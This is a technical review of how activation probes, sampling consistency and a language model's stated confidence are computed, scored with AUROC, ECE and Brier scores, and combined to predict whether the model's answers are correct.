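# Combining activation probes, sampling consistency and verbalized confidence to predict whether a language model's answer is correct

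## The three signals, how each is computed, and how predictors are scored

A correctness predictor takes a question and a language model's answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct. A hospital or law firm can use that probability to decide which answers to show, which to withhold and which to have a person check. The wording of an answer is a poor guide to its correctness, because language models often write false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Researchers use three other signals. They train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally while it reads and answers, they measure how much several sampled answers to the same question agree, and they ask the model how confident it is.

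Suppose that a user asks a model which city housed Australia's parliament before Canberra did, and the model correctly answers "Melbourne". A probe on the model's internal state returns 0.71. Sampling ten more answers, with some randomness, gives Melbourne six times, Sydney three times and Adelaide once, so 60% of them match the original answer. When asked for its confidence as a percentage, the model writes 95. In this invented example, all three signals support the answer, but to different degrees, and none of the three scores is guaranteed to equal the rate at which such answers are correct.

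### Labels, domains and transfer

Finding that rate requires a set of questions with known answers. Each answer gets a correctness label of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, by a criterion the researcher picks. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, points out that papers use different tests of correctness, such as an exact string match or sameness of meaning, often without specifying them, and then compare their results as if the labels were the same. Automatic graders also make mistakes. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) had people check 200 machine-graded answers and found agreement on 195. All five errors came from the grader for symbolic mathematics, which had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting.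 A predictor trained on such labels learns the grader's systematic errors as well as what makes answers correct.

Transfer means taking a predictor fitted on one kind of question, the source domain (for example, trivia), and using it on another, the target domain (for example, school arithmetic). It succeeds to the extent that the predictor still separates right answers from wrong ones and its probabilities still match how often the answers are right.

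The definitions below assume one question and one answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that such definitions do not extend easily to agents, models that take many steps and use tools, because an early error affects later steps and a score for each step is weak evidence about the whole run.

### Activation probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds one vector per token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called the hidden state. Write h for the hidden state at one chosen layer and one chosen token. A probe is nearly always a logistic regression on that vector:

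p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training the probe changes only the weights w and the bias b, not the language model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the weighted sum for the Melbourne question is 0.9, the probe returns 0.71.

To fit w and b, the researcher runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, stores the hidden states, grades the answers, and chooses the values that best predict the grades. Because a hidden state can have more entries than there are training questions, a probe can fit its training data almost perfectly and still predict poorly on new questions, so only its score on questions left out of training is meaningful.

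The researcher must also choose which layer to read, usually by trying many. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge in training data shows up in model behaviour, fits a separate logistic regression on standardized inputs at every layer and keeps the layer that ranks answers best on a development set. The development set has to be separate from the test set, because picking the best of thirty layers on the test questions would overstate the probe's performance.

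The choice of token has a larger effect on what information the probe can use. If the probe reads the last token of the prompt, its score is a forecast made before the model has written anything. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is usually cited as the origin of this idea. It drew 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share of correct ones at the last token of the question. It named this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The training adjusted the whole model, not just a small classifier on top, so P(IK) takes more compute than a probe. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) left the models unchanged and trained linear probes on activations taken after the question and before the first generated token. The probes predicted whether the coming answer would be correct, in three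 families of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

A probe on the prompt gives the same score whatever the model then answers. In the Australian example, the score would still have been 0.71 if the model had sampled "Sydney". A probe on the last token of the finished answer can score the two answers differently, because the hidden state there depends on the answer as well as the question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that probes on states after the solution have lower calibration error than probes on states before it, throughout most of the network. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) reads the hidden state at a token belonging to each option and trains the probe to predict whether that option is right.

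A probe that reads the finished answer can be trained on the model's own answers or on answers from elsewhere. *LUMOS* builds one correct and one incorrect example per question, taking the incorrect answer from the model's own output where possible and otherwise from the remaining answer choices. This suits its purpose of measuring how much knowledge a model retains, but it has two drawbacks for a predictor in use. First, half the training examples are correct, whereas a deployed model may be right 30% or 90% of the time, so the probe's probabilities will be off until someone recalibrates them. Second, some of the training answers may be ones the model would never have written.

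Ghosh and colleagues meant to record activations only at the last prompt token, but an early version of their pipeline kept recording while the model generated its answer, so output tokens leaked into data that were supposed to precede the answer. They fixed the error and added a test. A paper that reports a strong forecast from the prompt alone should say how it ruled out this leak.

Probes can also be trained to predict something other than correctness. The probes of Ghosh and colleagues predict whether a model's sampled answers will disagree more than the median for that model and dataset. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses hidden states to predict semantic entropy, the sampling measure described next. Neither method needs correctness labels for training. A result labeled "probe" is therefore hard to compare with others without knowing the probe's training target.

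### Sampling consistency

A language model produces a probability for every possible next token. If the software always takes the most likely token, the model gives the same answer to a question each time. If it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the answers vary, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Sampling consistency uses this variation to predict correctness, because an answer the model gives repeatedly is more likely to be correct.

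Consistency is hard to measure because one answer can take many forms. "Melbourne", "It was Melbourne" and "The parliament sat in Melbourne" are different strings with the same meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures the spread of meanings instead of strings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a general detector of arbitrary errors in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They used ten samples per question, which has become common.

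1. Draw N answers to the same question. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, draw ten at a temperature of 0.8.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, a judgement that a second model makes, either a small one built for textual inference or a general language model. The test has to run both ways. "Melbourne" entails "a city in Victoria", but "a city in Victoria" does not entail "Melbourne". The standard procedure is greedy: take each answer in turn, put it into an existing group if it matches a member of that group, and otherwise start a new one.
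3. Compute the entropy of the group shares. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the fractions of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

For the ten answers about the Australian parliament, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The three terms are 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230, which sum to an entropy of 0.898 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different answers would give the maximum of ln 10, or 2.303. Some papers, such as *HalluScan* (2026), divide by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.39 in this example.

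The agreement rate is a simpler alternative. It is the share of samples in the largest group, here 0.6, and it ignores how the rest are spread. Six Melbournes and four samples of one other city give an agreement rate of 0.6, as do six Melbournes and four different wrong cities, but the entropy is 0.673 in the first case and 1.228 in the second. Entropy describes the question rather than a particular answer, so it stays at 0.898 whether the model shows the user "Melbourne" or "Sydney". Since a correctness predictor has to score the answer shown, the share of samples that agree with that answer is often a more useful input. Here that share is 0.6 for Melbourne and 0.3 for Sydney.

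Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways of computing the group shares. One weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it. The other, which they call the discrete version, counts answers, as in the example. They report that the discrete version performs about as well, and they used it for GPT-4 because outside researchers could not get its token probabilities at the time. Implementations differ in which version they use, and the choice is not always documented. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detectors, requires the log-likelihood of each sampled answer and uses a different entailment model from some earlier implementations.

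A score based on ten samples is noisy and can take only a few values. If a model would answer "Melbourne" 60% of the time in the long run, about nine in ten batches of ten samples will contain between four and eight Melbournes.

The grouping step adds its own errors. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch date of a television service. Some samples gave only 1998, and others gave 1 October 1998. Their procedure put these in separate groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the samples agreed for most purposes.

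More sampling does not help detect a self-consistent error, which is a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time. If all ten samples had said Sydney, the entropy would be 0 and the agreement rate 1. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method targets arbitrary errors and is unsuited to consistent ones, such as misconceptions absorbed from training data. Liang and colleagues show one such case on a small model, a mathematics question where the sampled answers agree on a wrong result while the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is only one example, but it shows why a probe and a consistency score might complement each other.

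### Verbalized confidence and P(True)

The third signal is the model's own statement of its confidence. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) showed how well prompting alone could elicit confidence from models already tuned on human feedback. The prompts asked for confidence as a number or in words, and requested it either together with the answer or in a separate stage.

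Three formats are in use, and Ghosh and colleagues put all of them to the same models.

- **Numeric.** The model writes a whole number from 0 to 100. Other scales work the same way: *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) has the model report a score from 0, no belief in the answer, to 10, full confidence, and divides by ten.
- **Word scale.** The model picks one of five labels, from "certain" down to "no idea".
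- **Answer or pass.** The model may answer or decline, under a stated rule: one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one, nothing for passing.

The numeric format is often not the most informative, although it appears to be. Ghosh and colleagues found that 13,121 of 15,000 numeric replies from the Qwen2.5 models they tested were 90 or higher, which makes it hard to distinguish one answer from another.

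When a model states its confidence in words, each word must be converted to a probability. The first method tried was to assign each word the model's accuracy on the answers where it used that word. This was dropped as circular because it used the correctness labels to compute the score that is supposed to predict them. A fixed table of values, set without looking at the results, replaced it.

The answer-or-pass format gives only one bit of information, but its meaning is clear. If a model has probability p of being right, answering scores p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p exceeds two thirds. A model that maximized its expected score would therefore pass whenever its confidence was below two thirds. Real models don't do this consistently, and scores from the three formats barely correlate with one another.

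Kadavath and colleagues measure P(True) by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reading off the probability that the model assigns to the "True" option as its next token. P(True) is easy to confuse with verbalized confidence, which is a number the model writes in its reply. A model that writes "95" when asked for a percentage might put 0.7 on "True".

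P(True) also depends on its set-up. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and sat near 50% for typical answers. Adding examples mainly improved calibration. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them clearly improved results on short-answer tasks and helped less on long-answer ones. This variant already combines self-evaluation with sampling consistency, because the prompt shows how much the samples disagree. When a paper reports gains from adding "self-evaluation" to other signals, the term could mean a stated number, P(True), or P(True) with samples shown, so it is worth checking which.

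### What each signal costs and requires

The signals differ in price and in the access they require, and this often decides which ones a developer can combine.

| Signal | What the developer must be able to read | Extra computation per question | Correctness labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the prompt | Hidden states | Almost none; the model computes them anyway | Needed to train the probe |
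| Probe on the finished answer | Hidden states | Almost none | Needed to train the probe |
| Sampling consistency, counting version | Text only | About ten generations, plus grouping by meaning | Not needed to compute the score |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | One short reply | Not needed to compute the score |
| P(True) | Probability of the next token | One short pass over question and answer | Not needed, though a few examples help |

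Hidden states are available to anyone running an open-weight model and to the company that runs a closed one. Outside users of a closed model usually see only text, and sometimes token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues had neither hidden states nor token probabilities for GPT-4, so they could not compute their probe baseline or the probability-weighted form of semantic entropy.

Ghosh and colleagues estimate that sampling takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary inference. Grouping ten answers with the greedy procedure adds at least 18 entailment checks, when all ten agree, and up to 90, when all ten differ. These checks take little compute for short answers, and for long solutions, generating the ten answers takes most of the compute.

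A probe needs labeled data for training, but once trained it can be the fastest option. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares a probe at the question position with output-based scores on medical questions for four open models. The probe beat sampling consistency by 6 to 11 points of AUROC, a ranking score defined below. It beat P(True) by 4 or 5 points on the two smallest models, tied with it on Llama-3-8B and came within a point of it on Qwen2.5-7B. On the larger models, the probe's remaining advantage was speed, since it needs only one pass over the question and no generated answer.

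Stated confidence takes little compute and needs no special access, but the model must respond sensibly when asked for it. Ghosh and colleagues included a 7-billion-parameter base model with no instruction tuning. It used essentially two of the five verbal labels, and they had to exclude its stated confidence on all six datasets.

### Scoring a predictor

A predictor can rank incorrect answers above correct ones, or it can rank answers properly but assign them inaccurate probabilities. Common scores penalize these two errors to different degrees.

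AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because only the order of the scores matters, AUROC applies to any score, including raw entropy with its sign reversed.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual accuracy. Researchers sort predictions into bins by probability, take the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a predictor assigns 0.8 to a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, the gap for that group is 0.2. Semantic entropy can be computed without labels, but it must be mapped to a probability before ECE can be calculated,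 and fitting that mapping takes labelled examples.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is the correctness label. Lower is better. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared version of the calibration gap, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the accuracy within each bin departs from the overall accuracy, so it is high when the predictor sorts answers into groups that differ in accuracy. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the base rate, the share of all answers that are correct, so no predictor can change it. The equation holds only approximately when predictions vary within a bin.

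In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right, and three predictors estimate the probability that each answer is correct. The first assigns 0.7 to every answer. The second assigns 0.9 to 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and 0.5 to the other 500, of which 250 are right. The third uses the same two groups but assigns them 0.99 and 0.8.

| Forecaster | AUROC | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
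|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.9 or 0.5 | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.170 |
| 0.99 or 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.195 | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.219 |

The forecaster who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a predictor that assigns 50% to everything. The overconfident forecaster has a worse Brier score than the constant one, even though its forecasts better separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Replacing its two confidence values with better-calibrated ones would fix this. Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than poor resolution, because recalibration cannot add resolution to a predictor that has none.

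Ghosh and colleagues preregistered the prediction that sampling consistency would be the best calibrated of their three signals and stated confidence the worst. But on pooled test data the three ECE values were statistically indistinguishable, between 0.036 and 0.043. They then selected the 842 test questions for which all three signals were available, which had a base rate of 0.28.

| Signal | ECE, 15 bins | ECE, 10 bins | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
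|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (word scale) | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe (trained on disagreement) | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and sampling the worst. The order reverses for resolution and the Brier score, and sampling has twice the resolution of stated confidence. All three signals beat the Brier score of 0.202 that a constant forecast of 0.28 would get, so each carries some information about correctness, though stated confidence carries the least. Its good calibration comes largely from staying close to the base rate. ECE also depends on how predictions are binned, and using 10 bins instead of 15 cuts the probe's ECE by a third. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each bin, while Ghosh and colleagues use bins of equal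 width, so ECE values from the two papers are not strictly comparable.

The resolution figures may also overstate how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones within a dataset. The 842 questions come from ten combinations of model and dataset, some much easier than others, and Ghosh and colleagues calibrated each signal separately within each combination. A score calibrated this way can gain resolution just by reflecting that a whole dataset is easy, even if it carries no information about which questions the model got wrong.

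## Whether the three signals carry different information

Combining signals improves a correctness predictor only if the signals are wrong about different answers. Suppose a probe and a consistency score are both high for the same 15 wrong answers out of 100. Averaging the two scores leaves those 15 near the top of the ranking. If each signal is instead high for a different 15 wrong answers, averaging moves all 30 down, because each has a low score from the other signal.

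For scores that follow normal distributions with equal spread, a formula gives the size of the gain. Take two signals that each reach an AUROC of A, and let ρ be the correlation between their scores among answers with the same label. The best weighted sum of the two has an AUROC of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(A) × √(2 / (1 + ρ)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For two signals with an AUROC of 0.75 each, the results are:

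| Correlation ρ | AUROC of the best weighted sum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.830 |
| 0.5 | 0.782 |
| 0.9 | 0.756 |

The correlation between two signals has to be measured separately on right and wrong answers. Across all answers, any two useful signals correlate because both tend to be higher when the answer is right. A correlation near zero does not guarantee that combining the signals improves prediction, because random noise also has zero correlation with other signals and adds no information.

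### Checks to run before building a combiner

A researcher who has the scores and the correctness labels can test for complementary mistakes without training a combined predictor on all the data.

The simplest check is a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two signals order the answers. It should be computed within one dataset. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one dataset and 20% on another, and two signals each equal the dataset's accuracy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The signals have zero correlation within either dataset but a correlation of 0.9 across both, because each signal depends on which dataset a question came from. Ghosh and colleagues saw this effect when they pooled models and datasets. The correlation between raw stated confidence and their probe was 0.086, but it rose to 0.83 after they calibrated each signal within each combination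 of model and dataset, which they attribute mostly to differences in difficulty.

Another check is to compute the probe's AUROC on only the questions where all ten sampled answers agree. Consistency gives all of these answers the same score and cannot rank them, so a probe AUROC above 0.5 is evidence that the probe has information consistency lacks. The estimate is stable only if enough of these answers are wrong.

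The most direct way to check whether a second signal adds information is to measure how much it raises resolution. The hypothetical forecaster described earlier assigned 0.9 to 500 answers and 0.5 to 500 others, and had a resolution of 0.040. If a second signal splits the 500 answers rated 0.5 into a half with 80% accuracy and a half with 20% accuracy, resolution rises to 0.085. If both halves are 50% accurate, it stays at 0.040. This check requires a small trial combination of the signals, which the researcher should score on questions not used to fit it.

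### The audit of all three signals

Ghosh and colleagues measured all three signals on the same models, which is unusual. They set their hypotheses and the criteria for passing them before collecting results. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six question sets: popular and obscure entities from PopQA, hard factual questions from SimpleQA, school arithmetic from GSM8K, and easier and harder problems from the MATH competition set. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set has 500 questions, 100 of which are for testing.

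Stated confidence was inconsistent across the three formats used to elicit it. The rank correlation was 0.13 between the numeric format and the word scale, 0.25 between the word scale and the answer-or-pass format, and −0.07 between the numeric and answer-or-pass formats. All three fall below the 0.60 minimum that the audit had set for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. Even when a model stated a confidence of 90 or higher, it chose to pass 26.8% of the time once a wrong answer carried a penalty. Because a signal this inconsistent is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything else, its 0.086 correlation with the probe may reflect noise as much as independent information.

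The probes were trained to predict sampling disagreement, not correctness. Ghosh and colleagues found moderate agreement between probe and consistency in most combinations, which would be expected from this training target and is little evidence of how far a probe trained on correctness overlaps with sampling. The probes also became informative at different depths, on average about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for reasoning. The planned test of this difference, with five layers, was marginal (p = 0.052 in a permutation test). A follow-up with 21 layers, designed after those results, gave p = 0.004, and about half of the gap came from GSM8K. In 9 of the 11 factual combinations with a valid probe, a classifier that saw only the words of the question matched or beat the probe at the probe's earliest informative layer. At their best layers the probes were ahead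 in all 11, by 0.04 to 0.13 of AUROC, but choosing the best of 21 layers on the scored questions inflates their scores.

On the 842 matched questions, consistency had the highest resolution and stated confidence the lowest, but these figures describe each signal alone. Consistency may already contain all the information in the other two signals, or it may miss errors that they detect. The audit does not report the resolution of a combination, so its results don't show which is true.

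The study gives some evidence about where stated confidence and consistency disagree. In the planned analysis, which used a cutoff of 0.5, 90 answers had low stated confidence and high consistency, and only 9 had the reverse. Most of this imbalance is an artefact of the cutoff, because calibrated stated confidence never exceeded 0.5 in eight of the nine combinations. Without a cutoff, the difference between the two scores averaged −0.006, with a standard deviation of 0.114. The length of the question and the presence of years, digits or several entities did not predict this difference, so a combiner could not have used these features to decide which signal to trust here.

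### Errors that every sample repeats

Self-consistent errors, the wrong answers a model repeats when sampled again, are the clearest case for a second signal. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) takes the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely token, then samples 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. It counts a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 have the same meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, tested on trivia questions and the science questions of SciQ, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more frequent. Sampling therefore misses a larger share of the mistakes that larger models make.

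To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built one test set in which every error is self-consistent and another in which every error varies across samples, with the same number of errors in each. The figures below are simple averages of their AUROC values over two datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Varying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
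| Token probability of the answer | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, since correct answers can hardly have lower entropy than self-consistent errors. The probe's 0.81 is more informative because it comes from answers on which sampling doesn't help. This comparison resembles the tie check described above, although the correct answers need not be unanimous. However, Tan and colleagues trained the probe on the same type of error they tested it on, and a probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse.

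Their remedy, the cross-model probe, relies on different models making different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The method passes the question and the original model's answer through a second model, the verifier, and trains a separate probe on the verifier's hidden states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores, with the weight chosen on validation data.

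How much of the gain comes from complementary mistakes depends on the verifier. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to SciQ questions, the original probe reached 0.825 on self-consistent errors. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier reached 0.813 alone, and the two together reached 0.845, so they must have misranked different answers. A probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama verifier reached 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination with the original probe. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen verifier, the best λ was 1, which gives the original model's activations no weight. A large verifier appears to help mainly through its greater knowledge. The method combines two probes and uses neither sampling nor stated confidence.

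### Crossing consistency with token probability

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the samples agree and whether the model gave the answer's tokens a high probability. This sorting does not use the model's stated confidence. The detectors it compares are consistency scores, token-probability scores (among which it counts P(True)) and a language-model judge that grades the answer.

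| Type of error | Samples agree | Token probability | Detectors that should find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Consistency, judge |
| Entrenched | Yes | High | Judge from an independent provider |
| Confabulation | No | Low | All three |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | Token probability, judge |

Chauhan tested this scheme on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 questions from each of four short-answer datasets. Chauhan measured complementarity as the share of wrong answers that exactly one of two detectors flags. For consistency and token probability, this share ranged from 0.21 to 0.42. It shows how many errors a perfect rule for choosing between the two detectors could recover, but not whether such a rule exists. Even a detector that flagged half of all answers at random would disagree with any other detector on about half of the errors.

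Chauhan points out that disagreements between consistency and token probability fall into the Drift and Knotted cells by construction, so they cannot confirm the scheme. Better evidence comes from disagreements between the consistency score and the judge. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, 72% of these were on wrong answers where the samples agreed, which is where the scheme predicts that consistency will fail to detect the error. The evidence from question types is more mixed. Errors about rare entities fell most often into the Confabulation cell for all three models. Errors about popular entities fell mostly into the Entrenched cell, but there were only 45 such questions, and for two of the three models the pattern did not differ clearly from that of ordinary questions.

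No combination of output signals helped predict errors on unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset. The three models confidently made up answers in 88% to 93% of their responses. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and the AUROC of P(True) dropped from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331. An ensemble's AUROC stayed between 0.41 and 0.61 across different weightings. Chauhan places most of these errors in the Entrenched cell, but the chosen consistency score was zero on every question for GPT-4o and Gemini, so the placement of their errors depends only on token probability.

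Activations did slightly better. Chauhan trained probes to predict whether Llama-3-8B's trivia answers were correct, then applied them to the unanswerable questions. The probes scored 0.43 at the last layer, 0.63 at layer 8 and 0.61 at layer 24. After correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was still distinguishable from chance. This signal is weak and comes from one model, but it is the only one a combiner could have used on these questions.

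### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA consists of questions that can lead a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on it for four models in *The Confidence Manifold*. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, P(True) 0.44 to 0.64, and probes 0.80 to 0.94. They argue that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so any score computed from its output reflects what the model believes, not whether it is true.

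The gap may overstate what a probe adds in practice, because the probes classified correct and incorrect answers from the dataset, not answers the model wrote. Semantic entropy scores the question rather than the answer, so it could not rank a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. The advantage disappeared on three ordinary datasets. For Qwen2-7B, P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95, while a simple classifier on the hidden states, which compares an answer's distance to the average correct and average incorrect answer, reached 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues therefore claim an internal advantage only on adversarial questions. The size of the gap on those questions is also uncertain, because they report P(True) for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA as 0.64 in one comparison and 0.48 in another.

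### Hedging and semantic uncertainty

A model can also express doubt in the wording of its answer, without being asked for a number. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a judge model score how much doubt each sampled answer expressed, and averaged the scores for each question. They compared this average with semantic entropy, a measure of sampling consistency, on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open). They then fitted a logistic regression on both measures to detect false answers, but did not include a probe trained on correctness.

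The table sets the correlation between the two signals beside the gain in AUROC over whichever signal was better alone.

| Model | Dataset | Correlation | Better signal alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | PopQA | 0.05 | 0.712 | 0.757 | 0.045 |
| Mistral 7B | PopQA | 0.15 | 0.711 | 0.738 | 0.027 |
| Mistral 7B | NQ-Open | 0.24 | 0.653 | 0.690 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NQ-Open | 0.31 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.005 |
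| Llama 3.1 8B | NQ-Open | 0.38 | 0.653 | 0.660 | 0.007 |
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.46 | 0.715 | 0.730 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TriviaQA | 0.57 | 0.728 | 0.747 | 0.019 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.59 | 0.792 | 0.797 | 0.005 |

The three pairs with the lowest correlations have the three largest gains, as expected from the formula at the start of this section. For Qwen2.5 on PopQA, the combination scored 0.754, slightly below the 0.757 for hedging alone. Ji and colleagues describe the combination as better than semantic uncertainty alone, which is true in all nine cases, but its average gain over the better single signal is only about 0.018.

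Part of that gain may come from recognising refusals. A model that answers "I don't know" in every sample has an entropy of zero, the same as a model that is certain, so only the wording of the answers distinguishes the two. Llama refused 42.8% of the PopQA questions, where the gain was largest, and 5.4% of the TriviaQA questions, where it was smallest. Refusals cannot explain the whole gain, because Mistral refused only 6.1% of the NQ-Open questions and still gained 0.037.

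### Different signals for different errors

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort a model's errors by testing each question with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and several sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer. If no version does, the error is a confabulation when the model never expresses doubt and expressed uncertainty when it sometimes does. They do not regard expressed uncertainty as a hallucination.

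They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The seven uncertainty-based methods gave their highest average score to expressed uncertainty (0.61), then to confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). When the instructions allowed the model to answer "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% of wrong answers to 4%, and the detectors missed half of those that remained.

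Methods that use the wording of the output were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods that use internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions. Methods based on agreement between samples were the best of the three groups at correcting semantic illusions, which is a different task from detecting them. These differences support combining signals, but the comparison is rough because the groups contain between two and four methods, some methods belong to two groups, and the methods differ in much more than the signal they use.

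The word "confabulation" has opposite meanings in this literature. Chauhan, like Farquhar and colleagues, uses it for wrong answers that vary from sample to sample, which consistency detects well. Kim and colleagues use it for answers that stay wrong however the question is phrased. A self-consistent error fits neither definition neatly. A model may give the same wrong answer in 16 samples for one wording of a question but the right answer for another wording, which would make the error a semantic illusion. Sampling answers to several paraphrases might expose such an error, while repeatedly sampling one prompt cannot.

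### The case for redundancy

All three signals come from the same network. Its activations determine the probability of each next token, and therefore the confidence the model will state and how often its samples will agree. In principle, sampling and stated confidence add no information beyond what is in the weights and activations. But a linear probe uses only one vector from one position, and working out how often ten answers would agree may take as much computation as generating them. The overlap between the signals therefore has to be measured experimentally.

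The overlap could be large for stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence while answering or only when asked for it. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia. In their prompt, a line break follows the answer and comes before the request for a confidence rating. Adding a direction associated with high confidence to the activations at that line break raised the stated confidence, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same intervention at the token just before the rating worked best at layers 30 to 35. Replacing the line-break activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same.

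Kumaran and colleagues also blocked the final token from attending to the question and answer, which had no more effect than a control. With a short prompt, blocking its attention to the line break after the answer changed the stated rating about 21% of the time, compared with about 10% for the control. They conclude that the model stores an assessment right after its answer and retrieves it when asked. They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 7B and, with some exceptions, in a reasoning model.

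A probe can read that stored assessment directly. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six measures of token probability combined. In another analysis in the same paper, activations at the line break explained about 75%. If stated confidence mostly reflects these activations, it should add little information to a probe on the finished answer.

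The low correlation of 0.086 in the audit may depend on where the probes were placed, as well as on the noise in stated confidence. Ghosh and colleagues placed them at the last token of the prompt, before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues found that interventions at that position had no effect on stated confidence, and that linear decoding there explained only about 20% of its variance. A probe on a token after the answer would probably overlap more with stated confidence.

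Sampling may also carry much of the same information as a measurement that takes less computation. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang use the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at the first meaningful word of the answer. They divide the entropy of those probabilities by its maximum, ln 100, and subtract the result from 1 to get a score. If a model is unsure whether to say Melbourne or Sydney, the uncertainty is already visible at that word. On PopQA and TriviaQA, with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this score reached an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten samples and 0.700 for the model's stated confidence.

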